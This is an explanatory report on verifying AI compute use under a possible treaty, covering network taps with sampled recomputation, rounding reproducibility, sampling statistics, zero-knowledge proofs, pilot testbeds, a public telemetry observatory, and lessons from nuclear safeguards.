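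The bound falls to 5.9% of capacity in the most restricted case, in which the verifier can rerun the declared work under known operating conditions. Whether that uncertainty is acceptable depends on the size of the site. If the same percentage applied to H100s, then over 90 days it would be about 7×10^21 FLOP on a sixteen-chip testbed, which is below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and about 7×10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2, which is more than Grok 4's entire training run.

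## Recording and re-running the work: network taps and recomputation

Recomputation checks a chip's calculations instead of its energy use. The operator records the chip's inputs and outputs, and the verifier has a random sample of the work rerun on a computer it trusts. Network taps on the cables stop the operator from changing the records afterwards.

### From snapshots to taps

Yonadav Shavit described an early version in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind). Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about their training runs to explain the snapshots, and inspectors could check the explanation. Inspectors would have to trust the operator's own chips, because the firmware ran on them.

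Researchers next worked on settling disputes with less computation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats a training run and, if the result differs, searches for the step where the two runs diverged. The search starts by comparing the runs at their halfway points and keeps halving the remaining stretch, so a run of a million steps needs about twenty comparisons. *Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within one step, so a referee has to compute only that operation. But both schemes require someone to repeat the whole run, which no inspector could afford for a run like Grok 4's.

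Baker and colleagues included network taps among their methods in 2025. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, and several co-authors produced the most detailed designs in 2026. Their designs place the recording equipment outside the chips and re-run only random samples of the work. Cankaya thinks rival states should stop trying to build a processor that both can trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the doping of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

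### One request, from capture to re-run

The designs rely on hashes, short fingerprints of data. The same data always gives the same hash, the hash reveals nothing useful about the data, and in practice nobody can find other data with the same hash. An operator who hands over a hash is therefore committed to the original data without revealing it.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows one user's request through the system:

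1. The request enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes travel out over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same ones. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or keeps it reproducible, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
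4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre, over a link that carries data only one way.
5. The operator supplies the matching data. Two computers, one trusted by each side, check it against the hashes and run the job again.
6. If the computers agree, a minimal result goes to both sides, such as the list of hashes that passed.

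An operator fails the check if it cannot produce data matching a hash. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. If the two computers disagree, no information leaves the room.

The order of these steps matters because the operator commits to every record before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the system can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as the chance of exposure multiplied by the state's loss if exposed is larger than the gain from cheating.

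### What a tap at the boundary can miss

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a tap for sites with 100,000 chips or more. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world and copies the traffic. To stop an operator from smuggling out data in the exact timing of packets or in header fields that may hold any number, it also re-times the packets and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Each side contributes to the random numbers, so neither can choose them alone. Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

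A tap of this kind makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but it doesn't directly stop the work. Chips behind the tap could still train a model in secret, though the operator would then have to smuggle out the model or its answers inside traffic that a re-run can account for. Guards and sensors would also have to rule out other routes, such as an unrecorded cable or a radio transmitter.

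Regularly erasing the chips' memory is one way to limit hidden training behind a tap, because it destroys any half-trained model. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, describes how to prove an erasure to someone who doesn't trust the machine. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. That is too short to recalculate the data, so a machine that answers correctly in time must have stored it, which leaves room for almost nothing else.

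Amodo tried the full wiping procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and measured the speed of the calculations on a server with Nvidia H200s. It estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or about 3% of the day if done daily. Including the disks raises the time to around 24 hours. Devices that can exchange data must all be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move the hidden model between them. In a large cluster, that means stopping every connected server at once.

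### Why the same calculation can give two answers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip sums long lists of products in this way, and its software chooses the order of addition partly by batch size, the number of requests it is processing together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers on the same chip, and occasionally a different word, depending on how busy the server is. An operator could blame rounding for any small mismatch, or hide messages or extra work within the tolerated differences.

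In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues allow for some rounding noise and test whether the differences between the provider's output and a re-run are too large for noise to explain. The provider declares the model, the number format, the settings for choosing words, and the starting value of its random number generator. The verifier then runs the same input and output through the declared model. With the same random numbers, an honest provider's words should nearly always match the verifier's, whereas a different model or a lower-precision number format produces more and larger mismatches. Cankaya points out in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that a statistical test can limit the amount of hidden communication but cannot rule it out.

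Cankaya's alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips. Of these, only the batch size normally changes while a model is in use, so the operator would have to record one extra whole number per forward pass. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, which gave different answers each time because their parallel threads add results in whatever order they finish.

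An operator can instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version from the company Thinking Machines Lab, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit. Most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered the whole model. Huawei's chips and Google's TPUs would need their own versions of this work.

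Exact rounding can also reveal some hidden work, because adding an undeclared request to a batch changes the batch size, which can change the rounding in the declared requests' results. But when the chips were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the results were the same at every batch size Cankaya tried, so an extra request would have left no trace in them. Long prompts are common in agents' work, and an inspector would need another check for them, such as the time or energy each batch takes.

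### Inference and training

Most of this evidence concerns inference. DiFR and Cankaya's bit-exact tests both cover models that have already been trained, and Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap mainly for sites that serve outside customers.

For training, *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reproduced runs exactly across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision than necessary and recording how to round borderline values. Its largest model had 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as Apertus. Verde's protocol also covers training, but neither approaches the scale of a run in which tens of thousands of chips add up their results at every step.

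Training is harder to re-run than inference. To repeat an inference request, the verifier needs the finished model, which stays the same for weeks, and at most a few megabytes of text. To repeat a training step, it needs the model exactly as it was before that step, along with the running averages the training software keeps for each parameter. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, this data takes up about a terabyte for a model the size of Apertus, and it changes with every step.

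Even a single training step would also take a lot of computation to repeat. If 200,000 chips work on a step for one second, a sixteen-chip facility would need about three and a half hours to repeat it, assuming the model fits in its memory. To match the rounding, the facility would also have to combine results in the same order as the 200,000 chips did. Checking one operation at a time, as Verde does, would reduce the computation, but the operator would have to commit to many more intermediate results.

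### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of a site's work would fail a re-run and the verifier checks n random samples. Each sample misses the hidden work with probability 1 − f, so

**chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of the work is hidden, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of catching at least some of it. This doesn't depend on the size of the site, so 300 samples work as well for a million chips as for a thousand. For the same reason, an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

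But most proposed rules limit the size of a training run, and a run of fixed size is a smaller share of the computation at a larger site. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, a million H100s perform about 3.1×10^27 FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.03% of the total. With 300 samples, the verifier would have a 9% chance of catching it.

| Site (H100s, 90 days) | Samples to catch a run of 10^24 FLOP | Samples to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP |
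|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | Site too small |
| 10,000 | 92 | Site too small |
| 100,000 | 930 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,300 | 92 |
| 1,500,000 (Colossus 2) | 14,000 | 140 |

These numbers are for a 95% chance. An operator using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, as the draft treaty assumes, would need only two-fifths as many chip-hours for the hidden run, so the verifier would need two and a half times as many samples.

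Even so, re-running the samples takes little compute. If each sample is one chip working for one hour, 9,300 samples take 9,300 chip-hours, which five H100s could do within the 90 days. The site's million chips deliver over 2 billion chip-hours in that time. The verifier's work grows in proportion to the site's. Cankaya expects a real system to screen millions of jobs a day, far more than this calculation requires.

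False alarms are a bigger problem at large sites. If one in a thousand honest jobs fails its re-run because of a memory error or a mistake in the records, 300 samples will usually produce no false alarms, but 9,300 will produce about nine, each of which might look like cheating to a suspicious government. Exact rounding helps by removing the most common innocent reason for a mismatch. Cankaya also proposes that the two sides test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate them.

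The formula also assumes that a sample containing hidden work always fails, and that the verifier samples from everything the chips did. An operator would try to break both assumptions. It could leave hidden work out of the records, and every recorded job would then pass, however many the verifier checked. The verifier therefore has to draw its samples from all the chip-hours the site could have delivered and demand an explanation for each, including idle ones. The operator could also use a small part of every chip's time for hidden work, instead of all the time of a few chips. Each declared job would then still give the right answer, and the verifier would have to notice that it ran slightly slower than it should.

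A power meter would help little. At a million-chip site, even when the verifier can re-run the declared work, the meter reading cannot rule out hidden work over a hundred times the size of a 10^24 FLOP run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a stated calculation gives a stated result. The operator can produce one without revealing its model's parameters, so the two sides would not need a sealed room or a second computer. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback, to adopt if they become practical.

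The main obstacle is that the proofs are slow. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says they have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference they cover. It adds that Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois and others have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

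With random sampling, the operator has to prove very little of its work, so it may be tolerable for each proof to take a lot of computation. In small experiments, a proof has taken roughly a million times as much computation as the original work. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2×10^11 FLOP to produce one. At that ratio, proving 9,300 sampled tokens would take about 2×10^21 FLOP, which one H100 could do in two months. If each proof also had to cover 10,000 earlier tokens of the conversation, the total would rise to about 2×10^25 FLOP, which is substantial but still only 0.6% of what the million-chip site does in 90 days.

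Under the same assumption, proving training would take much more computation. One second of work by 200,000 chips is about 8×10^19 FLOP, so proving a single step would use nearly 3% of the million-chip site's output over the 90 days. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computation a training run used, which may be easier to prove.

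The proofs also require a calculation that gives the same result every time, so they don't avoid the rounding problem. And a proof that a declared job was correct doesn't show what else the chip did, so the verifier would still need taps or some other way to account for the rest.

### Amodo's pilot and status report

According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Its announcement gives no detection rates or costs. The pilot should show whether the taps and DiFR work together on real machines, but not whether they work at a site with thousands of racks.

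Amodo has also graded the engineering work that remains, in a status report on the taps and recomputation proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*. That is a plan for slowing AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two other projects summarise the grades: *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Fides counts 17 workstreams, of which 4 are active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain. (These add up to 18, so one of the counts must be wrong.) The grades that the two summaries mention are:

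| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for making inference reproducible |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; inference software that is reproducible by design; reproducible network traffic; adversarial testing of recomputation |
| Not on track | Security of the re-run servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; devices that block covert signals |

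The algorithms are the most advanced part of this approach. Most of the neglected work is in installing the equipment and protecting it from a hostile operator, and that work grows with the number of cables. A team that can guard the taps on one rack by hand would need a different method for ten thousand. Lucid, which is preparing its own trial on sixteen chips, calls scaling to a hundred thousand chips an unsolved problem, and considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and verifying their installation.

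### A tap on every link

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measured what hardware one network tap needs. Engineers sent traffic at up to 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centres, to a server with 32 processor cores. The server could hash all of it when the packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but it fell behind on short ones. A specialised Nvidia network processor, which would take up much less room, reached only 162 gigabits per second. Newer links run at 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second.

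That means roughly one server for every link. Amodo thinks this is unlikely to be acceptable where a scheme must cover 10,000 links or more, since the hashing servers alone would fill nearly 500 racks. It expects some schemes will need custom chips, or chips that engineers can reconfigure for the task, and plans to test the reconfigurable chips next.

The number of links to tap depends on where the taps go. In Nvidia's standard H100 servers, each of the eight chips has its own 400-gigabit link to the rest of the cluster. Tapping all of these at a site with 100,000 chips would take 100,000 hashing servers, eight times the number of AI servers. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $35,000 per chip, 1% is $350, far less than the price of the hashing server each chip would need.

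Storage would be a bigger problem, because a fully loaded 400-gigabit link carries about 4.3 million gigabytes a day in one direction. The operator couldn't keep that much data for thousands of links, so it would have to regenerate the traffic on demand, packet by packet, but ordinary network software splits data into packets differently each time. Amodo says the most important open question is what exactly to hash and how to make it reproducible.

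Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of this by tapping only the links that carry prompts and answers, where traffic is much lighter. The operator would divide its site into sealed groups of chips, each with a tapped connection to the outside and no connection to other groups. The size of the groups then decides how much training an operator could hide inside one. For a site like Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e:

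| H100e in each sealed group | Groups to tap | Most a group could train in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94,000 | 5×10^22 |
| 320 | 4,700 | 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 3×10^24 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 3×10^25 |

Enforcing the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in this way would therefore take about 4,700 sealed groups, and more if the operator used 8-bit arithmetic. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would take fewer than 50. Daily memory wipes would allow larger groups, because a hidden run would have to start again each day.

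Sealed groups suit a site whose operator says it only runs finished models. They cut the connections across the cluster, which would make a large, permitted training run impossible. An agreement that allowed such runs would have to leave those connections in place, so the verifier would need taps on the heavily loaded links or other evidence of what passed through them.

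## Trials on working clusters: a sixteen-chip testbed and a proposed public observatory

Researchers have tested power meters and recomputation mostly in laboratories, where they ran the machines and also designed the cheating methods. Two newer plans would run such tests on clusters that other people already use. Lucid Computing, which develops tools for checking where chips are and how much power they draw, plans to install a complete verification system on sixteen chips and have an independent team attack it. Under a separate proposal, public supercomputers would publish readings from thousands of chips and a record of what the chips were doing.

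### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing is building its testbed inside an unnamed government-funded research institute in Europe. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. Together they form a sixteen-chip cluster, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. The servers will continue their normal work, so a badly designed device could slow or interrupt users' jobs.

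Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers free use of a data-centre cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they learn. They can practise installing sensors and cables there, but the cabinet cannot reproduce the conditions of a working cluster, because AI chips are not guaranteed and it has none of the fast links used in training clusters. The company advises against using it to measure what large workloads look like.

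The European testbed is meant to check three claims by the operator:

| Claim | Evidence | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Each server has an identity anchored in its hardware, and auditors check its location | That nobody has copied the identity or moved the chips to another server |
| How they are used | The operator's signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | That the readings are genuine and would look different if the chips did other work |
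| Which model is loaded | A signed statement from the processors | The chips' manufacturer and its handling of secret keys |

The system gathers this evidence in several steps:

1. Before a server starts, a security module checks the firmware (built-in software) of its components and establishes the server's identity. The module later signs the power readings, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed on the way to the verifier.
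2. The processors sign a statement of which software and model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic entering and leaving the server.
4. Another computer in the cluster compares all these signals with the list of jobs and checks them against the agreed rules.
5. That computer issues a signed receipt containing a hash of the previous receipt. Anyone who changed an old receipt would break the chain.

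The network card records measurements of the traffic but not its contents. This protects users' data, but it also means the verifier could not use these records to re-run a job, which it could do with the hashes from a network tap. Lucid plans to develop prototypes for recomputation during the project and have them attacked too.

The claim about the loaded model depends on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts what it is working on and certifies which software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. For instance, a customer could confirm that a company is running the version of a model that outside evaluators tested.

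But confidential computing offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and is hard for outsiders to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to fill some gaps in the available information with informed speculation. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept a statement that depends on an American company's keys. Re-running a sample of answers could test the same claim with less trust in the manufacturer.

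Model size is another obstacle. According to the workshop report, current versions of confidential computing are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes. The testbed's sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so they could not hold such a model.

### Builders and testers

Lucid will build and repair the system, but the host institute will decide how to attack it, and Lucid will not review the test plan in advance. The testers will try to forge evidence, move data past the network controls and tamper with the hardware. The results will be published whether or not the system withstands these attacks, under a protocol set before testing begins.

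This division addresses a weakness in earlier work. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of improving their monitor and looking for ways around it, with 20 families of evasion, but the same team did both. People who attack their own design can easily miss the flaws they overlooked when they built it. The publication rule also removes the temptation to report only successful tests.

The institute has some conflict of interest as a tester, because it also hosts the cluster and may not want anyone to damage its hardware or interrupt its users. But it knows the building and the machines as well as a cheating operator would, which should make the attacks more realistic.

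Not every design is ready for such a trial. Cankaya wants critics to look for flaws in the tap-and-recompute system on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. A paper review is cheaper than a laboratory test, but it cannot reveal a badly fitted cable or a fault that appears only under load.

### What would count as success

Lucid has set four acceptance targets:

- The system estimates compute from power use with an error of at most 10%, measured against H100 benchmarks.
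- It detects any unauthorised change in the chips' location.
- It detects network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid fixes every security flaw found during testing that ranks as "high" or "critical" on the usual industry scale.

A 10% error would matter much more at the frontier than on the testbed. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, a 10% error for sixteen H100s would be about 5×10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring. The same error for Colossus 2 would be about 5×10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's entire training run. Random errors on individual chips would partly cancel at a large site, but an error shared by every chip would not.

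The target also concerns benchmarks, for which the tester knows the right answer. An operator with something to hide could choose calculations that use unusually little energy, so the error could be much larger in practice. None of the targets sets a minimum detection rate for training hidden among inference, or a maximum rate of false alarms. The system could meet all four targets and still leave an inspector unsure whether a cluster had run only inference, which is one of Lucid's example claims.

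The project is due to last 18 months. At the end, Lucid intends to release its design, the format of the job lists and receipts, the testing method and instructions for installing the devices. It does not appear to have published any test results by early December 2026.

### From two servers to 12,500

Lucid says this will not be a "treaty-grade" system. It cannot check chips that nobody has declared or fitted with the equipment, and it can measure and limit hidden leaks of information but not eliminate them. Lucid calls scaling up "unsolved", and the first difficulty is the number of devices to install and check.

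At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would need 12,500 security modules. Inspectors would have to confirm that each is genuine and that no cable bypasses the network controls. If this took half an hour per server, one inspector working full time would need more than three years. Inspectors would also have to return whenever engineers replaced a part.

A small trial also gives little information about rare faults. Even if both servers ran for the full 18 months, they would log only three server-years, which a site with 12,500 servers accumulates in about two hours. A device that wrongly reported a violation once every three server-years, on average, might well raise no false alarms on the testbed, but it would raise about eleven a day at the large site.

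A successful trial would still be useful for larger systems, because their servers could carry the same security modules and network cards. An attack that failed on one server would probably fail on the others. The trial would provide much less evidence about how thousands of chips exchange data during a large training run, or how many staff an inspectorate would need.

### The observatory proposal

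A 2026 proposal for an "Open Compute Verification Observatory" responds to the shortage of data. Public clusters around the world would contribute readings from their chips to an open archive, beginning with the power, temperature and memory figures that Nvidia chips already report. Each reading would carry a label stating what the chip was doing. Researchers could use the archive to develop classifiers, attack them and compare them on different hardware. Hosts could later add network taps, external probes and cryptographic methods.

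The paper's central argument is that publicly funded projects that train open models can supply such data, because they have large clusters and little reason for secrecy. Frontier developers have runs of the right size but probably would not share the labels, which would describe their methods. Independent researchers share their labels but have few chips.

The existing datasets support the point about independent researchers. Gargiulo and Kulp have released power recordings, as has Kimpson, but each set comes from a single H200. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together. Readings from a run like that of Apertus, which used up to 4,096 chips, would cover about 500 times as many chips as Rahman and Tajdari's largest run.

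The proposed observatory would start with Alps, the machine that trained Apertus. Because the Apertus team published its code and data, outsiders could check many of the labels themselves. Alps also runs weather models and other scientific work, so researchers could measure how often a classifier misclassifies that work as AI training.

Alps already measures much of what the observatory would need, but it does so for energy accounting. Slides from CSCS, the Swiss centre that operates Alps, describe power counters on each node that update about ten times a second. Job records use these counters but keep only one report, at the end of each job. The central management system collects readings less often than once a second.

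The difference matters because the method for tracking a training run's rhythm needs at least two readings a second. The counters are fast enough, but someone would have to save their readings throughout the run. Storage should not be a problem, since nine readings a second from 4,096 chips for 90 days come to about 290 billion numbers, which would fit in little more than a terabyte.

With such records, researchers could test whether the rhythm of a synchronised run becomes clearer with the square root of the number of chips. By that rule, it should be 16 times as clear on 4,096 chips as on 16 chips. If the readings from Alps fit the rule, researchers would have better grounds for extending it to Colossus 2, which has about 140 times the capacity of Alps. Otherwise, they would learn that the rule had failed before any agreement relied on it.

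Alps alone would not be enough, since the great majority of its AI chips are GH200s. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public system with 6,128 H200s, could add readings from another type of chip, but Nvidia makes both. The archive would still lack readings from the Huawei chips at Horinger and from Google's TPUs.

### An analogy with satellite navigation

The proposed observatory is modeled on Galmon, a volunteer project that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and official channels gave almost no information. Within about two months, volunteers had built their own network of receivers, which reconstructs the satellites' clocks and orbits and reports anything odd. The volunteers needed no treaty, because the satellites broadcast their signal to everyone and the European Union publishes its format.

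The comparison is encouraging about speed, but the author acknowledges that it is weaker on access. Volunteers could pick up Galileo's signals with an antenna, whereas a chip's readings stay inside the data centre, so every host has to agree to release them. Some operators may not record them. No one was trying to deceive the Galileo volunteers with false signals, and a state hiding a training run would have a strong reason to falsify its readings.

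### Objections to a voluntary scheme

Critics could object that only the clusters nobody worries about would join. The author accepts this, but replies that the observatory would exist to record what real clusters look like and to show that institutions in several countries can work together on measurement, not to verify its members. The answer is good as long as public runs resemble the ones that inspectors would later have to check. A classifier fitted to Apertus might do badly on a frontier run with different software, far more chips and long periods of reinforcement learning.

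Participants could also forge their readings, since the operator controls the software that reports them. Under the proposal, the archive can begin with imperfect data and add stronger safeguards later, such as signed readings and external probes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another way to judge how busy a chip is, using its response times and memory delays. These signals can be observed without trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

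A Swiss public centre has little motive to forge anything, so honest mistakes may be the more immediate problem. Mislabelling training as permitted work could stop a monitor from detecting it, as happened in Kimpson's tests. A shared archive could spread such an error to everyone who used it, so its managers would need to check the labels before releasing them.

The most serious objection is that voluntary participation might be mistaken for real verification. A company could publish some harmless readings, present itself as open to inspection and argue that binding rules were unnecessary. The author concedes that the observatory would not be enough for a treaty and hopes it could be a first step towards one, but that does not really remove the danger. The observatory could reduce it by publishing data and error rates without ever certifying a participant's compliance.

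### Why public clusters might go first

Both plans depend on public institutions, which have more freedom to host experiments than companies competing to release models. An open-model project also has less to lose if a sensor reveals something about the model, because it publishes the model anyway. Other users of the same machine may be more concerned about leaks, and a host would have to keep their work out of the archive or get their consent.

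The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal discloses in *Verifying The Stack* (2026) that it is the security consultant, approved by the US Commerce Department, for the AI chips in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the Saudi university KAUST. The arrangement is a precedent for giving a third party a formal role at a public research centre, although a security consultant is not a treaty inspector.

The observatory's author favours Switzerland for its tradition of hosting international cooperation. American and Chinese researchers might agree to work on the same measurements in Lugano even though neither government would admit the other to its own data centres. They would learn how the instruments behave on a machine whose operator is helping them.

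Lucid's testbed will have determined attackers but only sixteen chips, and the observatory, which would have thousands, would not have attackers at first. Neither plan includes a trial in which someone tries to hide training on a large public machine. Such a trial could be fairly cheap, since running a disguised training job on 400 of Alps' chips for a day would cost around $19,000 at about $2 per chip-hour. Researchers who had not seen the labels could then try to find the job.

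## How nuclear verification grew from small installations to large ones

Writers on AI verification often point to nuclear inspection, which also began small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear energy to weapons, at first inspected only small reactors. It took about seven years to extend its rules to large reactors and most kinds of fuel plant. In 1988, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their verification methods on two full-sized nuclear explosions.

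### From small reactors to large ones

The IAEA's board approved the agency's first inspection system on 31 January 1961. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) set out the system, which covered small research facilities, reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and the nuclear material in those reactors. A state had to submit each reactor's design for approval, keep records of its nuclear material, send regular reports and admit inspectors, who would audit the records and measure the material. IAEA records show that the United States offered four of its own reactors for inspection, including two at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Governments might similarly offer public computing centres for AI monitoring.

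The number of inspections depended on the amount of material. A reactor that used or produced 1 to 5 kilograms of plutonium or its equivalent a year could have one routine inspection, and every further 5 kilograms allowed another, up to six. The likely measurement error between visits could not exceed 0.2 kilograms, which is 4% of 5 kilograms, so inspectors did not need very precise measurements.

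On 26 February 1964, the IAEA's board extended the system to reactors of 100 megawatts or more. *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), a short supplement, mostly extends the old table of inspection frequencies upwards. Where the table would require more than twelve inspections a year, inspectors could enter at any time. The extension needed few new techniques because most reactor fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count, and a larger reactor has more of them.

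A revised system followed in 1965. The board approved it provisionally in February, without dissent, and put it into effect after the member states had noted it on 28 September, according to the legal scholar Willrich. It kept the records, reports and inspections, and the board then added rules for other kinds of plant:

| Date | What the rules newly covered | Maximum routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
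| January 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts | Six visits a year |
| February 1964 | Larger reactors | Access at all times for the largest |
| September 1965 | Revised system for reactors of all sizes | Twelve visits a year, or access at all times above 60 effective kilograms |
| 1966 | Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel | Access at all times above 5 effective kilograms a year |
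| June 1968 | Plants that convert uranium or make fuel | Access at all times above 5 effective kilograms |

"Effective kilograms" weight nuclear material by how useful it would be for a bomb, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% count as 0.16.

Some of the rules became less strict as the system spread. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) replaces approval of a plant's design with a review of whether the plant can be inspected effectively. A state can seal its stockpiles of raw uranium and have them routinely inspected only once a year. The Agency cannot ask a state to stop a plant unless the board explicitly decides that it should. MIRI's draft AI treaty is much stricter, since operators would have to switch off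 any chips that inspectors could not confirm were compliant.

### Plants that handle material in bulk

A reprocessing plant chops up used fuel and dissolves it in acid, so inspectors can no longer count assemblies. They have to measure volumes and concentrations, then check whether the totals balance:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock**

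The material balance would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were lost, but in practice it never is, and the error grows with the size of the plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the balance has a typical error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 130 kilograms. Stealing 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 260 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

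More frequent stocktaking helps, but it interrupts production, and a patient thief could still take a little each month. Meeting the 1961 standard of 0.2 kilograms with the same 1% error would require taking stock after every 20 kilograms, or more than once a day.

The rules for reprocessing plants require monthly reports and let inspectors into all but the smallest plants at any time. At plants handling more than 60 effective kilograms a year, the IAEA expected to keep inspectors there continuously. Later agreements made accounting for nuclear material the main method but added "containment and surveillance", such as seals and cameras, to show whether anyone had moved material between measurements. They also required the Agency to report how much material was unaccounted for and how accurate that figure was.

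These additions did not fully solve the problem. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* revisits the analyst Marvin Miller's argument that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. Miller thought missing the goals mattered because they were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked. The IAEA had extended its rules to these plants in 1966, which gave it the right to inspect them, but its measurements were still not accurate enough to meet the goals.

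### Measuring each other's explosions

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other mainly with seismometers, which record the shaking of the ground. Analysts converted the size of a seismic wave into explosive power with a formula of this kind:

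**seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site**

A and B came from past explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The site correction was difficult because hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives an example from Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test.

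The United States had no Soviet explosion of known yield that it could use to set the correction. In 1977, Air Force advisers recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields of Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the choice of a smaller correction.

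The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet government at first objected that such close access would allow spying, but it dropped the objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

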